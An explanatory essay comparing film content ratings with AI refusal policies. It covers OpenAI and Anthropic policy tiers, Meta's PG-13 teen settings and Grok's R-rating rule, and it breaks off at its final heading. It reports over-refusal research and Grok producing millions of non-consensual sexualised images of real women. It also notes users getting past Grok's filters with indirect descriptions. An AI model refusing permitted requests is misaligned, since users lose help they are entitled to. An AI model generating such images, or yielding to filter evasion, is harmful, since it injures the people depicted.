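# Graded content ratings as a model for calibrating AI refusals

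## How film ratings and AI refusals work

A content rating places a film, game or programme on an ordered scale according to the audience it suits. Each level of the scale is a tier, and a ratings board assigns works to tiers. In the United States, the film ratings board is the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), a division of the studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association (MPA). In the United Kingdom, it is the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC).

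Developers of AI assistants have a similar problem. They have to decide what the model will provide when people ask for violent stories, sexual material, facts about drugs or dangerous instructions. Often the model either answers or refuses. American film regulation also had only two outcomes for more than thirty years, and how the industry abandoned that system is relevant to whether AI developers could do the same.

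### From one seal to a scale

American studios began policing their own films largely to keep government out. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films were commerce and not protected as free speech, and state and city censorship boards each demanded their own cuts. The studios' association, then under Will Hays, adopted the Motion Picture Production Code in 1930. From 1934, its Production Code Administration required films to have a certificate of approval before release, and releasing one without a certificate carried a $25,000 fine, according to the association's *"G" Is for Golden* (MPAA, 2018).

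According to CARA's *The Movie Rating System* (2010), examiners under the Code either approved a film as moral or disapproved it as immoral. They had no verdict for a film that suited adults but not eight-year-olds, so one standard applied to every audience. The reason given in one version of the Code was that small communities were "readily reached by any sort of film". Even for adult audiences, the rules barred ridicule of clergy, sympathy for criminals and, in an early version, interracial relationships.

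The Code lost its authority in stages. In 1952 the Supreme Court reversed itself and brought films under the First Amendment. *Some Like It Hot*, full of things the Code forbade, was one of the biggest hits of 1959. In 1966 Jack Valenti, the association's new head, spent three hours with Jack Warner of Warner Bros. discussing two phrases in *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*. They cut "screw" and kept "hump the hostess". A few months later the Code office denied its seal to *Blow-Up*, which contained nudity, and MGM released the film anyway through a subsidiary. In April 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the power of states and cities to bar children from books and films that they could not deny to adults. Legislatures could now write age-based rules, but the industry introduced its own first.

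On November 1, 1968, the association introduced four ratings: G for general audiences, M for mature audiences, R for films closed to under-16s without a parent or guardian, and X for films closed to under-16s altogether. CARA describes this as the end of approving and disapproving films, but the Motion Picture Association's *Motion Pictures Rating System* (1968) presents the ratings as an extension of the Code. It keeps a list of standards on brutality, nudity and profanity, and withholds the Code seal from X films. The MPAA (2018) says that a pamphlet for parents had replaced the Code by 1970, though Evelyn Renold wrote some years later in *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* that X films still did not receive the seal.

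Renold, who served on the board as a student intern in 1971, also counted the cuts. Of about 107 films the board rated in those three months, 48 were cut to its specifications to get a lighter rating. Renold resigned early and writes as an opponent, but the account gives a plausible motive for the cuts: an X instead of an R could cost a film as much as half its revenue. Much of the haggling over words and seconds of film, which Valenti had wanted to end, moved to the boundaries between ratings.

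The association has since revised the scale several times to fix different problems. Audiences misread M, so it became GP in 1970 and PG in 1972. The gap between PG and R then proved too wide. In 1984 *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, rated PG, showed a still-beating heart ripped from a man's chest. Parents complained, the director Steven Spielberg raised the matter with Valenti, and the association added PG-13 the same year. The association had never trademarked X, so pornographers could put it on their own films, and a rating once given to *Midnight Cowboy* came to mean pornography. In 1990 the association replaced X with NC-17, which had the same intended meaning but was trademarked.

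### How CARA rates a film

CARA now uses five tiers. The table condenses their definitions from the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) and CARA's *Ratings Guide*, a much fuller public account of the criteria. The association put the guide online in 2025 (Deseret News, 2025).

| Tier | Who may enter | Violence | Language and drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Anyone | Minimal, comic or very mild | Everyday expressions; no drug use |
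| PG | Anyone; parents should check first | Mild, usually without blood or visible wounds | Infrequent profanity; no drug use |
| PG-13 | Anyone; stronger warning for under-13s | Realistic or frequent, but generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent | Usually one use at most of the harshest expletive; some drug use possible |
| R | Under-17s only with a parent or adult guardian | Graphic, with evident injuries | Hard language; drug abuse |
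| NC-17 | Nobody aged 17 or under | Exceptionally graphic or brutal | Anything most parents would put off-limits |

For most films, the rating is advice. Anyone can see a film rated G, PG or PG-13. Parents can decide whether a child sees an R-rated film, but they must accompany the child. Only NC-17 excludes children even if a parent consents.

The board has eight to thirteen raters. Each is a parent with no other tie to the entertainment industry and has a child aged between five and fifteen when they join. Raters serve for at most seven years and leave earlier if their youngest child turns 21. CARA names its chair and senior raters publicly but keeps the others anonymous to shield them from lobbying. At least five raters watch each film in full, including the credits, and the panel watches about three films a day, NBC Los Angeles reported.

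Each rater fills in a preliminary ballot after the screening, before any discussion. A senior rater then leads the discussion, and a simple majority decides the rating, according to CARA's *Frequently asked questions*. The distributor can accept the rating, recut the film and resubmit it, or appeal to a separate board.

The rules tell raters to choose the tier that would best reflect the opinion of most American parents, whatever they think of the film themselves. This standard is partly testable, because one can ask parents. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,502 parents, 91% called the ratings helpful and 83% called them accurate. CARA paid for the survey, and parents' general satisfaction is weaker evidence than their agreement with ratings of individual films, but it is relevant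 to a board that aims to match parents' opinion.

A few fixed rules constrain the raters' forecast. Any drug use requires at least a PG-13, as does a single use of one of the harsher sexual expletives. A second use requires an R, though the raters can still give the film a PG-13 by a two-thirds vote if they think most parents would accept the words in their context.

Every rating above G carries a content descriptor, a short note on why the film received its tier. The descriptor for *Twister* (1996) was "intense depiction of very bad weather". A descriptor lists only the material strong enough to earn the tier, so a film rated R for "sexual content" may also contain unlisted PG-13-level violence.

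### A voluntary system and a legal one

CARA's tiers have no legal force. The association's rules require its member studios to submit their cinema releases. Other producers may release a film unrated, but most cinemas prefer rated films. Cinemas enforce R and NC-17 at the door because their trade body agreed to do so.

British film ratings are legally enforced through cinema licensing. The film industry set up the BBFC in 1912 to standardise decisions that belonged, and still belong, to the local councils that license cinemas. Section 20 of the *Licensing Act 2003* requires any licence to show films to restrict children's admission as either the BBFC or the council recommends. A manager who lets a child into an age-restricted film commits a licensing offence. Councils can be stricter or more lenient than the BBFC, as its *Film Licensing* explains. In 2002 several councils gave *Spider-Man*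 a PG or "PG12" where the BBFC had given it a 12, and Westminster banned David Cronenberg's *Crash* after the BBFC passed it for adults in 1997.

For video, the authority comes directly from statute. Under the *Video Recordings Act 1984*, a minister designates the body that decides whether a work may have a certificate, whether it is unsuitable below a particular age, and whether only licensed sex shops may supply it. The minister must first be satisfied that the body has arrangements for appeals and for taking account of public opinion. The BBFC cuts material that breaks the law and may refuse to classify a work if the whole of it does.

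In both countries, one body rates films and someone else controls admission. An AI developer commonly writes the rules, judges the content and controls access to it.

### What a refusal is and where it comes from

A refusal is a model's decision not to provide some or all of what a user asked for. It can come from three sources.

The first is training. A language model learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and its developer then trains it further on examples and comparisons of good and bad answers. Some of the good answers are refusals of harmful requests, and the model generalises from them to new requests, sometimes incorrectly.

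Developers also write policies down. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced a version of the company's document on how its models should behave, with a section meant to cover every reason OpenAI wants a model to refuse. A written policy affects a model only once the developer trains the model on it or includes it in the model's instructions, so the model's behaviour can differ from the text.

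Finally, many products run a separate filter, often a smaller model, that scores the request or the draft answer and blocks it if the score passes a cut-off. The user usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model's training, a written rule or the filter. Correcting it would take more training in the first case, a rewritten rule in the second and a different cut-off in the third.

Over-refusal is refusing a request that the policy, properly applied, would allow. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a process that has frozen a computer because the request contains the word "kill". *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) builds a test from requests like this, which sound unsafe but are safe. The test has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones, with the words likely to trigger a refusal marked in each. The trigger can also be outside the request. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025),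 in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, studied models that answer from documents retrieved by a search, and found that harmful text in those documents led models to refuse harmless questions.

Researchers commonly score refusals the way one scores a detector. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses two quantities:

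- recall = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests
- precision = harmful requests refused ÷ all requests refused

Over-refusal lowers precision. Models trained with R2D, one of two earlier methods tested in the paper, refused harmful requests at a high rate but often refused many more harmless ones too. Models trained with SafeChain, the other method, refused fewer harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. The paper's own method struck a better balance but still led to over-refusal in some settings.

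Such a score requires labeling every request as harmful or benign, and the same label applies to every user. It can't represent a request that is fine from an adult but not from a twelve-year-old. The label also depends on whose policy is used. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) tested retrained models on a standard set of harmless prompts and found that most of their refusals were of prompts the original models also refused, such as requests for political positions. The paper suggests that the original developers' policy may have been stricter than the test's. If so, some of the refusals that the test counted as errors were ones the developers wanted.

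### Grading the answer by audience

The film boards' method, carried over to AI, has two steps. First, score the content on an ordered scale, without regard to who is asking. Then let the audience set the cut-off. If *s*(*x*) is the severity score of content *x*, and *t*(*a*) is the threshold for audience *a*, the model supplies *x* when

*s*(*x*) < *t*(*a*)

and otherwise refuses, or gives a safe completion, an answer with the harmful part left out. A policy with one rule for all users is the special case in which *t*(*a*) is the same for everybody.

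CARA's tiers fit this form when numbered from 1 (G) to 5 (NC-17). A film's score is the same for every viewer, but the threshold varies. A fifteen-year-old alone has a threshold of 4, so they can't see an R-rated film. With a parent, the threshold rises to 5, so they can. An adult has no threshold.

Keeping the steps separate helps two people who disagree about whether a teenager should read a certain scene find out whether they disagree about the scene or about the teenager. This is hard to do under a single yes-or-no rule. The drawback is that violence, sex, language and drugs all have to be rated on a single scale, which is a large part of why ratings need descriptors.

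Film ratings and AI refusals also differ in scale. A panel of parents can spend two hours on a finished film because one rating serves every later viewer. An assistant composes a new answer for each request, so software has to do the scoring during the conversation.

Assistants already vary their answers by setting and user. In OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, most guidelines were defaults that users and operators (businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) could override. Platform-level rules were fixed for everyone, and detailed instructions for building a bomb were always off-limits. This is a graded policy of a sort, but developers still have to decide how many levels to distinguish, for which kinds of content, and how much of the scale to publish. A filmgoer can read a film's rating and the reason for it on the poster before buying a ticket, but a user whose request is refused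 often doesn't learn how the system rated the request's severity or whether another user would have received an answer.

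## Deciding which harms depend on the audience

A film board can rate all films on one scale because almost all the harm it tries to prevent falls on the viewer. An AI assistant also gets requests whose answers could hurt someone other than the user. Before grading answers by audience, a developer has to work out whom each answer could hurt and whether the user's age or job matters.

### Four kinds of harm

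Exposure harm falls on the person who sees or reads the content, such as a nine-year-old who sees a realistic picture of a mutilated body. Misuse harm falls on other people because of what the recipient does with the content. Weapon instructions are the standard example. Content can also harm the person it depicts. A fake sexual image of a real woman humiliates her no matter who asked for it. Some harm comes from the relationship with the chatbot itself, when a user grows dependent on it or has a romance with it that crowds out other people.

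Film ratings are almost entirely about what viewers are exposed to. CARA's raters don't check whether an actor agreed to a nude scene or whether a character's bomb would work in real life. Contracts, libel law and criminal law protect the people on screen. A film also plays the same way for everyone and then ends, so viewers have little chance to form a relationship with it.

Since 1994, Britain's Video Recordings Act has required the BBFC to consider harm that viewers might do to society "through their behaviour" after watching how a video treats crime, drugs or violence. Feature films rarely contain instructions that would work, and the board can ask for cuts to the few seconds that do. An AI assistant, however, can supply working instructions and then answer follow-up questions when the user's first attempt fails.

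### One request of each kind

Age tiers suit a request for a graphic battlefield amputation scene in a story. CARA would probably give a film with that scene an R. The system can write the full scene for an adult and a version that doesn't show the amputation for a twelve-year-old. If it mistakes the twelve-year-old for an adult, the harm is limited to one child reading something too strong for them, and cinemas make the same mistake.

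Suppose a user has a trace of a dangerous virus and wants to grow enough to infect people. The user's age doesn't change the right answer, because a forty-year-old is no safer a recipient than a fifteen-year-old and is more likely to have a laboratory. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes a request much like this among its worked examples, with a flat refusal as the right answer.

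Whether a sexual image of a named colleague is acceptable depends on the colleague's consent, not on the age of the person asking. Sometimes a person consents by making the request. In another of OpenAI's examples, a short, balding professor asks to be roasted, and the model should comply because the professor is both the audience and the target. But a user could falsely claim to be the person in a photograph. A sexual image made by mistake can harm someone for years, whereas a mistaken roast does little harm, so a developer has good reason to refuse the image to everyone. Even Elon Musk's R-rating rule for xAI's chatbot Grok covers only imaginary adults.

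Finally, a user asks the assistant to play a girlfriend and talk every night. Age matters here, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. But a lonely man of 45 may be at greater risk of dependence than a sociable 17-year-old. The severity score can also miss this harm, because it rates one piece of content at a time, and dependence can build over months of messages that would each be rated G.

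An age tier can settle whether romantic roleplay is available at all, but limiting dependence requires looking at how each person, adults included, uses the chatbot over time. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape the values of its Claude models, applies this concern to users in general. Under it, Claude should avoid encouraging reliance on itself that isn't in the person's genuine interest, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

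### How OpenAI sorts content

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI divided disallowed content into three classes.

| Class | Examples | When the model may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors, real or fictional | Never, though non-graphic educational discussion is acceptable |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for weapons or illegal drugs; private personal data; political messages aimed at a particular person or group | Only when reworking text the user supplied, such as translating it |
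| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, extremist propaganda, hateful content | In suitable contexts, such as medicine, history, news or education, or when reworking the user's own text |

The classes depend on the content and its context, not on who is asking. The exception for reworking a user's own text is based instead on how much the answer adds. Someone who already has a document gains little from a translation that many other tools could produce.

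The Spec dealt with the audience separately, by giving every rule a level of authority. Nothing in a conversation could override a root-level rule, not even OpenAI's own system messages. OpenAI could vary a system-level rule by product or by user characteristics such as age. The rule on dangerous instructions was at root level and the rule on erotica and gore was at system level, so a user's age could change the rule for the clearest case of exposure harm but not for the clearest case of misuse harm.

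After the first Model Spec appeared in May 2024, many users and developers asked OpenAI for a "grown-up mode", and the company was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. It still ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, even for adults. An adult might get an explicit story about invented lovers, but not a fake sexual image of a neighbour.

The match with the four kinds of harm is only partial. The sensitive class also included extremist propaganda and hateful content, and the rules on both were at root level. The ban on sexual content involving minors extends to fiction, where no real child is involved, so harm to the person depicted can't be the only reason for it. Copyright, which OpenAI put in the restricted class, fits none of the four kinds.

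The current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including minimising harm. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. Those red lines rule out help with biological weapons, terrorism and child abuse, among other things. The table above describes the older text, but the new one keeps the division between fixed limits and adjustable defaults.

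OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares AI to basic internet infrastructure and argues that rules that could limit intellectual freedom should apply to everyone only where the company thinks they are necessary.

### How Anthropic separates limits from defaults

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment but keeps a few absolute rules. Askell and colleagues give three situations in which a firm rule is better than judgment: when mistakes would be severe enough that predictability becomes critical, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, and when, without a firm commitment, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model. Anthropic calls these rules "hard constraints" and reserves them for especially high-stakes behaviour. One of them, Fortune (2026) reported, forbids the model to give meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack.

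Manipulation is a serious problem for audience tiers, because if saying "I'm a virologist" unlocked an answer, people who wanted the answer would say it whether or not it was true. A hard constraint removes the incentive to lie, since nothing users say about themselves unlocks the answer.

Outside the hard constraints, Claude weighs considerations against each other, and much of its behaviour is a default. Operators can change many of these defaults, and users can change some of them within the operator's limits. *Claude's New Constitution*, a guide on an engineering blog, lists the handling of explicit content on appropriate platforms as something operators can adjust. This is a little like the arrangement in cinemas, in that the developer decides how far the threshold can move and the operator, which deals with the public, decides who comes in. A publisher of adult fiction that checks its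 subscribers' ages knows its audience better than Anthropic does.

Operators can also get the audience wrong. A permission for explicit content is only as reliable as the operator's age check, and a general-purpose app that turns the setting on for everyone no longer grades that content by audience.

### Why age tiers fail for misuse

The case against grading misuse harm by age is strong. Adults can pass instructions on to others, and you can't tell what someone intends to do from their age.

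An older brother can get around a film rating by lending an R-rated film to a ten-year-old, but the harm is mostly limited to that child. A working weapon design is as useful to the tenth person who receives it as to the first, and the people it hurts never requested it. Keeping the design from children doesn't protect those people if any adult can post it online.

Even if no adult passes restricted material on, an age limit doesn't screen for intent. Suppose ten million adults have access to a tier, and one in a million of them wants to kill strangers. Admitting those ten people hardly matters if the tier contains gory stories, but ten is far too many if it contains a reliable method for spreading a pathogen, and excluding children keeps none of them out. A film board can set its thresholds for the typical fifteen-year-old, but for serious misuse a developer has to set the threshold for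 the most dangerous person it would admit.

The assistant also has trouble identifying that person. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what the user will do with the answer. What users say about themselves may be false. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a 41-year-old father wants the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate. The model may give him general arguments for the other side but not persuasion tailored to him, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI also rejected any "good cause" exception for restricted and sensitive content, even for research that seems legitimate.

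A severity scale can still be useful for misuse. Under the 2025 rules, a model could describe methamphetamine, name its chemical components and explain its dangers, but could not give quantities, temperatures or reaction times. This graded answer avoids refusing a worried parent or a chemistry student outright. Its threshold is the same for every user, so it can be applied without identifying who is asking.

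### Verified professions as an audience

However, a single threshold set for the most dangerous adult also restricts a security tester who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and a vaccine researcher who needs to grow a virus. Askell and colleagues treat the risk of being too cautious as just as real as the risk of being harmful. The best reply to the case against tiers is that an audience can be defined by profession instead of age, provided that someone verifies the profession.

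Vetting users lowers the expected number of would-be killers among them, partly by shrinking the audience. Suppose a developer admits 5,000 researchers instead of ten million adults. Even if vetting did not screen out bad intent and the rate stayed at one in a million, the expected number would fall from ten to 0.005. Vetting should lower the rate too, since few murderers work at virology institutes and people whose names and employers are on file have more to lose.

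American law already restricts who may work with some organisms. Ebola virus is a Tier 1 select agent, so a laboratory must register with the government and its staff must pass a federal security assessment before working with it. These rules are a closer precedent for misuse harm than anything in film ratings.

AI companies have begun to do something similar. In February 2026 OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity use its models for defensive security work with fewer restrictions. An earlier OpenAI programme gave vetted life-science institutions more detailed answers on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, but still blocked help with weaponisation.

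A developer can't always do this by changing a setting. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the ban on dangerous instructions was at root level, so a system message such as "this user is a verified biologist" could not lift it. Credentialed access would need its own detailed policy or a separate model. Anthropic allows for separate models. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for general-access versions of Claude and mention that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

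Credentials also have limits, because they show a person's job but not their intentions. Thieves can steal accounts, and employees can email answers to other people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins would have passed almost any professional check. Credentials also favour people at well-known institutions over students, independent researchers and laboratories in countries where the developer finds vetting difficult.

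Verified access therefore makes most sense where professionals have a real need and a single leak would do limited damage. Many software exploits fit that description, particularly once a fix is available. A model should refuse to give instructions that could let one person kill thousands, whoever is asking, because a single leak could do too much damage.

### Sorting a request

Many requests carry more than one kind of harm. A novelist might ask for a bombing scene with graphic injuries and an accurate account of how the bomber built the device. The developer can score the two harms separately and give each its own threshold. If *s*ₑ(*x*) is the severity of the exposure harm and *s*ₘ(*x*) the severity of the misuse harm, the model supplies the whole answer only when

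*s*ₑ(*x*) < *t*ₑ(age) and *s*ₘ(*x*) < *t*ₘ(credential)

and no fixed limit applies. An adult novelist passes the test for exposure but not the one for misuse. A safe completion would keep the injuries and leave the bomb-making vague. A single combined score would hide the difference, and might lead the model to refuse the whole scene or to include the wiring.

The table applies this reasoning to some common requests.

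| Request | Main harm | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic battle scene | Exposure | Tier by age | The harm depends on the reader's maturity and mostly stops with the reader |
| Explicit sex between invented adults | Exposure | Tier by age | As above |
| Romantic roleplay with the chatbot | Relationship | Tier by age, with limits on dependence for adults too | Age is relevant but misses vulnerable adults |
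| Working exploit for a known software flaw | Misuse | Tier by credential | Testers need it, and a fix can limit the damage from a leak |
| Detailed methods in dual-use biology | Misuse | Tier by credential, excluding weaponisation | Researchers need them, and vetting shrinks the group with access |
| Methamphetamine recipe | Misuse | Same rule for all: general facts only | Anyone can pass a recipe on, and few users have a legitimate need for one |
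| Help with a weapon that could kill thousands | Misuse | Same rule for all: refuse | One bad recipient is too many |
| Sexual image of a real person | Person depicted | Same rule for all: refuse | The viewer's age is irrelevant, and consent is hard to verify |
| Sexual content involving minors | Person depicted, where the child is real | Same rule for all: refuse | No audience makes it acceptable |

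## Attempts to apply film ratings to AI

A developer that wants graded limits can write its own scale or borrow one that the public already knows. Meta borrowed the PG-13 film rating for teenagers on Instagram, and Elon Musk's company xAI borrowed the R rating for its image generator. Australia has used its own film classifications to define legal duties for chatbots.

### Meta and PG-13

On October 14, 2025, Meta announced that Instagram's accounts for teenagers would be "guided by" PG-13. Instagram placed users under 18 in the new setting automatically, and they needed a parent's permission to leave it. The setting would hide posts with strong language, risky stunts or marijuana paraphernalia, and block searches for words such as "alcohol" and "gore". Parents could choose a stricter setting. Meta has since revised the announcement twice, and its current title, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will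 Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), does not include PG-13.

Van Soest (2025) reported that PG-13 would also guide teenagers' "AI experiences" with Meta by default, so a chatbot should not give a reply that would feel out of place in such a film. Three days later, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) set out further rules for Meta's AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Teenagers could talk only to characters that kept to subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and romance was off-limits. The characters also had to avoid conversations that encouraged self-harm, suicide or disordered eating.

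These extra rules cover harms that a film rating would miss. A PG-13 film can show a teenage romance, or a girl telling her friend to skip meals, but a chatbot that says the same words to a fourteen-year-old is giving her advice. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version with more parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant.

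The MPA, which runs CARA, objected on the day of the announcement, saying that Meta had not contacted it and that any claimed connection with film ratings was inaccurate. Two weeks later it sent a cease-and-desist letter. According to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using 'PG-13'*, the MPA argued that Meta couldn't be guided by PG-13 without following the process behind it, in which parents watch a whole film and judge it in context. Meta appeared to rely on automated filters instead. *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that the MPA also demanded that Meta dissociate both its teen accounts and its "AI tools" from the ratings.

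The letter also made the trademark argument that people would think the MPA had approved Meta's use of PG-13 or was working with the company, The Washington Times (2025) reported. PG-13, unlike the old X, is a registered trademark, and the MPA's lawyer Naresh Kilaru argued that parents unhappy with Meta's filter would begin to doubt the film ratings too, according to Finnegan's *How Instagram's 'PG-13' Branding for Teens Unraveled* (2026).

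Meta replied that it had never claimed the MPA's board would assess Instagram posts, and called its use of the term "nominative fair use". This doctrine in American trademark law lets a business use another company's mark to refer to that company's product, as when a garage advertises that it repairs Volkswagens. It does not protect a business that suggests the mark's owner endorses it, as the MPA thought Meta had done.

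The two sides negotiated for months with a mediator and settled on March 31, 2026, without a court ruling. According to the Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta agreed to "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13 from April 15 and add a disclaimer. In it, Meta tells parents that the MPA neither rates content on Instagram nor endorses its settings, and warns that "the experience may not be exactly the same" as with a ratings board.

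Meta left the policies themselves unchanged. In April it extended them to more countries, according to its *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026). An AI developer can apparently also model its rules on the MPA's published criteria, but it risks a legal dispute if it advertises those rules under the MPA's name.

### Familiarity and false precision

The main argument for borrowing a scale is that parents already understand it. *Instagram announces new PG-13 content standards for teen users* (Najib, 2025) reported that Meta said it wanted to speak "the language of parents". In an Ipsos survey commissioned by Meta, 90% of American parents of teenagers said the new settings would make it easier to understand what their teen was likely to see. But *Instagram’s Borrowed Credibility*, a critique by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, points out that these parents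 were responding to a description of a system Meta hadn't yet introduced. Their approval of the idea is weaker evidence than a test of whether they could predict what the filter would allow.

The MPA's argument about human raters is too strong, because software can also be built to predict what most parents would think. Meta collected more than three million parent ratings of Instagram posts and used them to refine its guidelines. In September 2025 it asked British and American parents to review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers, and fewer than 2% of the posts drew objections from a majority of the parents.

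This is a useful test, but a teenager who scrolls through 300 posts a day could still see up to six that most parents would reject. Parents also reviewed only posts that Instagram had shown to teenagers. Public Knowledge notes that surveys of this kind, which Meta plans to run regularly, can't reveal what the filter wrongly hid. Meta's figures don't cover AI replies, but a developer that asked parents to review only the answers its chatbot gave would miss over-refusal for the same reason.

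A more serious problem is that the PG-13 standard is less exact when applied to anything other than a film. CARA usually allows one harsh expletive in a PG-13 film, a limit that works because a film has a beginning and an end. On Instagram, one expletive per post could mean hundreds in an evening, and a conversation with a chatbot can continue for months. CARA's rule doesn't specify whether to count by reply, by conversation or by day, so the developer has to decide.

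Meta also used only one tier of the five-tier film rating scale. Cinemas treat a 17-year-old and a 13-year-old differently, but Instagram's default applies the same limit to both. A single limit may suit a social network, where strangers can send messages as well as pictures, but it loses much of the gradation that makes film ratings useful.

Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram’s Use Of ‘PG-13’* objects to a single standard for teenagers in Kansas, Berlin and Lagos, and argues for defaults that families can adjust. CARA's ratings are meant to reflect the views of American parents only. The article also criticizes film ratings for being harsher on nudity than on violence. A developer that copies the scale will copy that preference, whether or not its users share it.

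Even so, the comparison has some value, because a parent who hears that a chatbot is about as strong as a PG-13 film has a rough idea of how much violence and swearing to expect. The phrase "age-appropriate" conveys much less. The comparison is unlikely to mislead anyone badly if the developer also publishes the rules its software follows, including those with no equivalent in film. Public Knowledge criticised Meta for announcing the comparison without specific rules or metrics, which left parents with little more than the familiar name to go on.

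### Grok and the R rating

xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, has a "spicy mode" for adult content. On January 14, 2026, Musk wrote that with adult settings on, Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", in line with R-rated films. He called this the de facto standard in America and said it would vary with the laws of other countries, according to BBC News' *X to stop Grok AI from undressing images of real people* (2026).

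On March 12 Musk gave a shorter version: "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." As Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk's Grok Is at Par With 'R-Rated' Movie Standards* (2026) points out, R covers violence, language and drugs as well as nudity, so the March statement allowed much more than the January one. It also dropped the condition that the people be imaginary, although the platform kept a separate ban on exploiting real people.

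An R rating sets only a loose limit on single images. CARA has no list of images that an R-rated film may contain, because its raters judge the film as a whole. A long war film with a few seconds of torture might receive an R, while a film made up of little else could receive an NC-17. An image generator can depict the torture without the rest of the film, and the user can keep asking for more.

Musk's rule also adopted the content limit for R-rated films without the age limit that cinemas enforce, under which children and younger teenagers need a parent with them. In January 2026 Apple's app store listed Grok for ages 13 and up, and Google's listed it for teenagers, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The organisation, which reviews media for families, described Grok's age verification as poor.

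xAI doesn't seem to have kept to R in practice either. WIRED found fully explicit videos that Grok Imagine had made of apparently synthetic women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. R-rated films rarely go so far. Users often got such material past the filters by describing it indirectly.

### Why an R limit would have missed the January images

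In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in real photographs. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that requests included "put her in a transparent bikini". Musk drew more attention to the feature on December 31 by sharing a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

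Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, also included men and children and estimated about three million sexualised images. It extrapolated its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 in a sample of 20,000 images.

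Many of these pictures were mild by film standards. The Center counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, but a woman in a bikini can appear in a PG film, so an R limit would have allowed such a picture. The pictures were harmful because the women in them were real and had not agreed to them. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised image of herself.

X first responded on January 8 by restricting image generation to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images but did not protect women from subscribers who altered their photographs. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such images wherever they were illegal. When Conger and colleagues wrote a week later, Grok's own app and website still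 let people make sexual content in private.

The new rule requires the model to recognise whether the person in a picture is real, which a film board never has to do. BBC News reported that the policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn asked how the model would know. An uploaded photograph is strong evidence that the person is real, but a written description of a neighbour is much weaker evidence. Months later, WIRED still found sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, although researchers told the magazine that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people.

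The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada treated the case as a question of consent. Its *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) found that a deepfake is personal information about the person it appears to show, even though the image is false. The companies therefore needed that person's express consent to make a sexual deepfake. They had no process for obtaining it and argued that the users who typed the requests were mainly responsible. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had built, hosted and commercially offered the tool. In June 2026 the commissioner recognised that the companies had added safeguards but found that they had not shown the safeguards to be effective.

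Two American attorneys general have since sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Musk's January rule included the key condition, "not real ones", but he had to add it himself because film ratings don't deal with consent.

### Classification law in New Zealand and Australia

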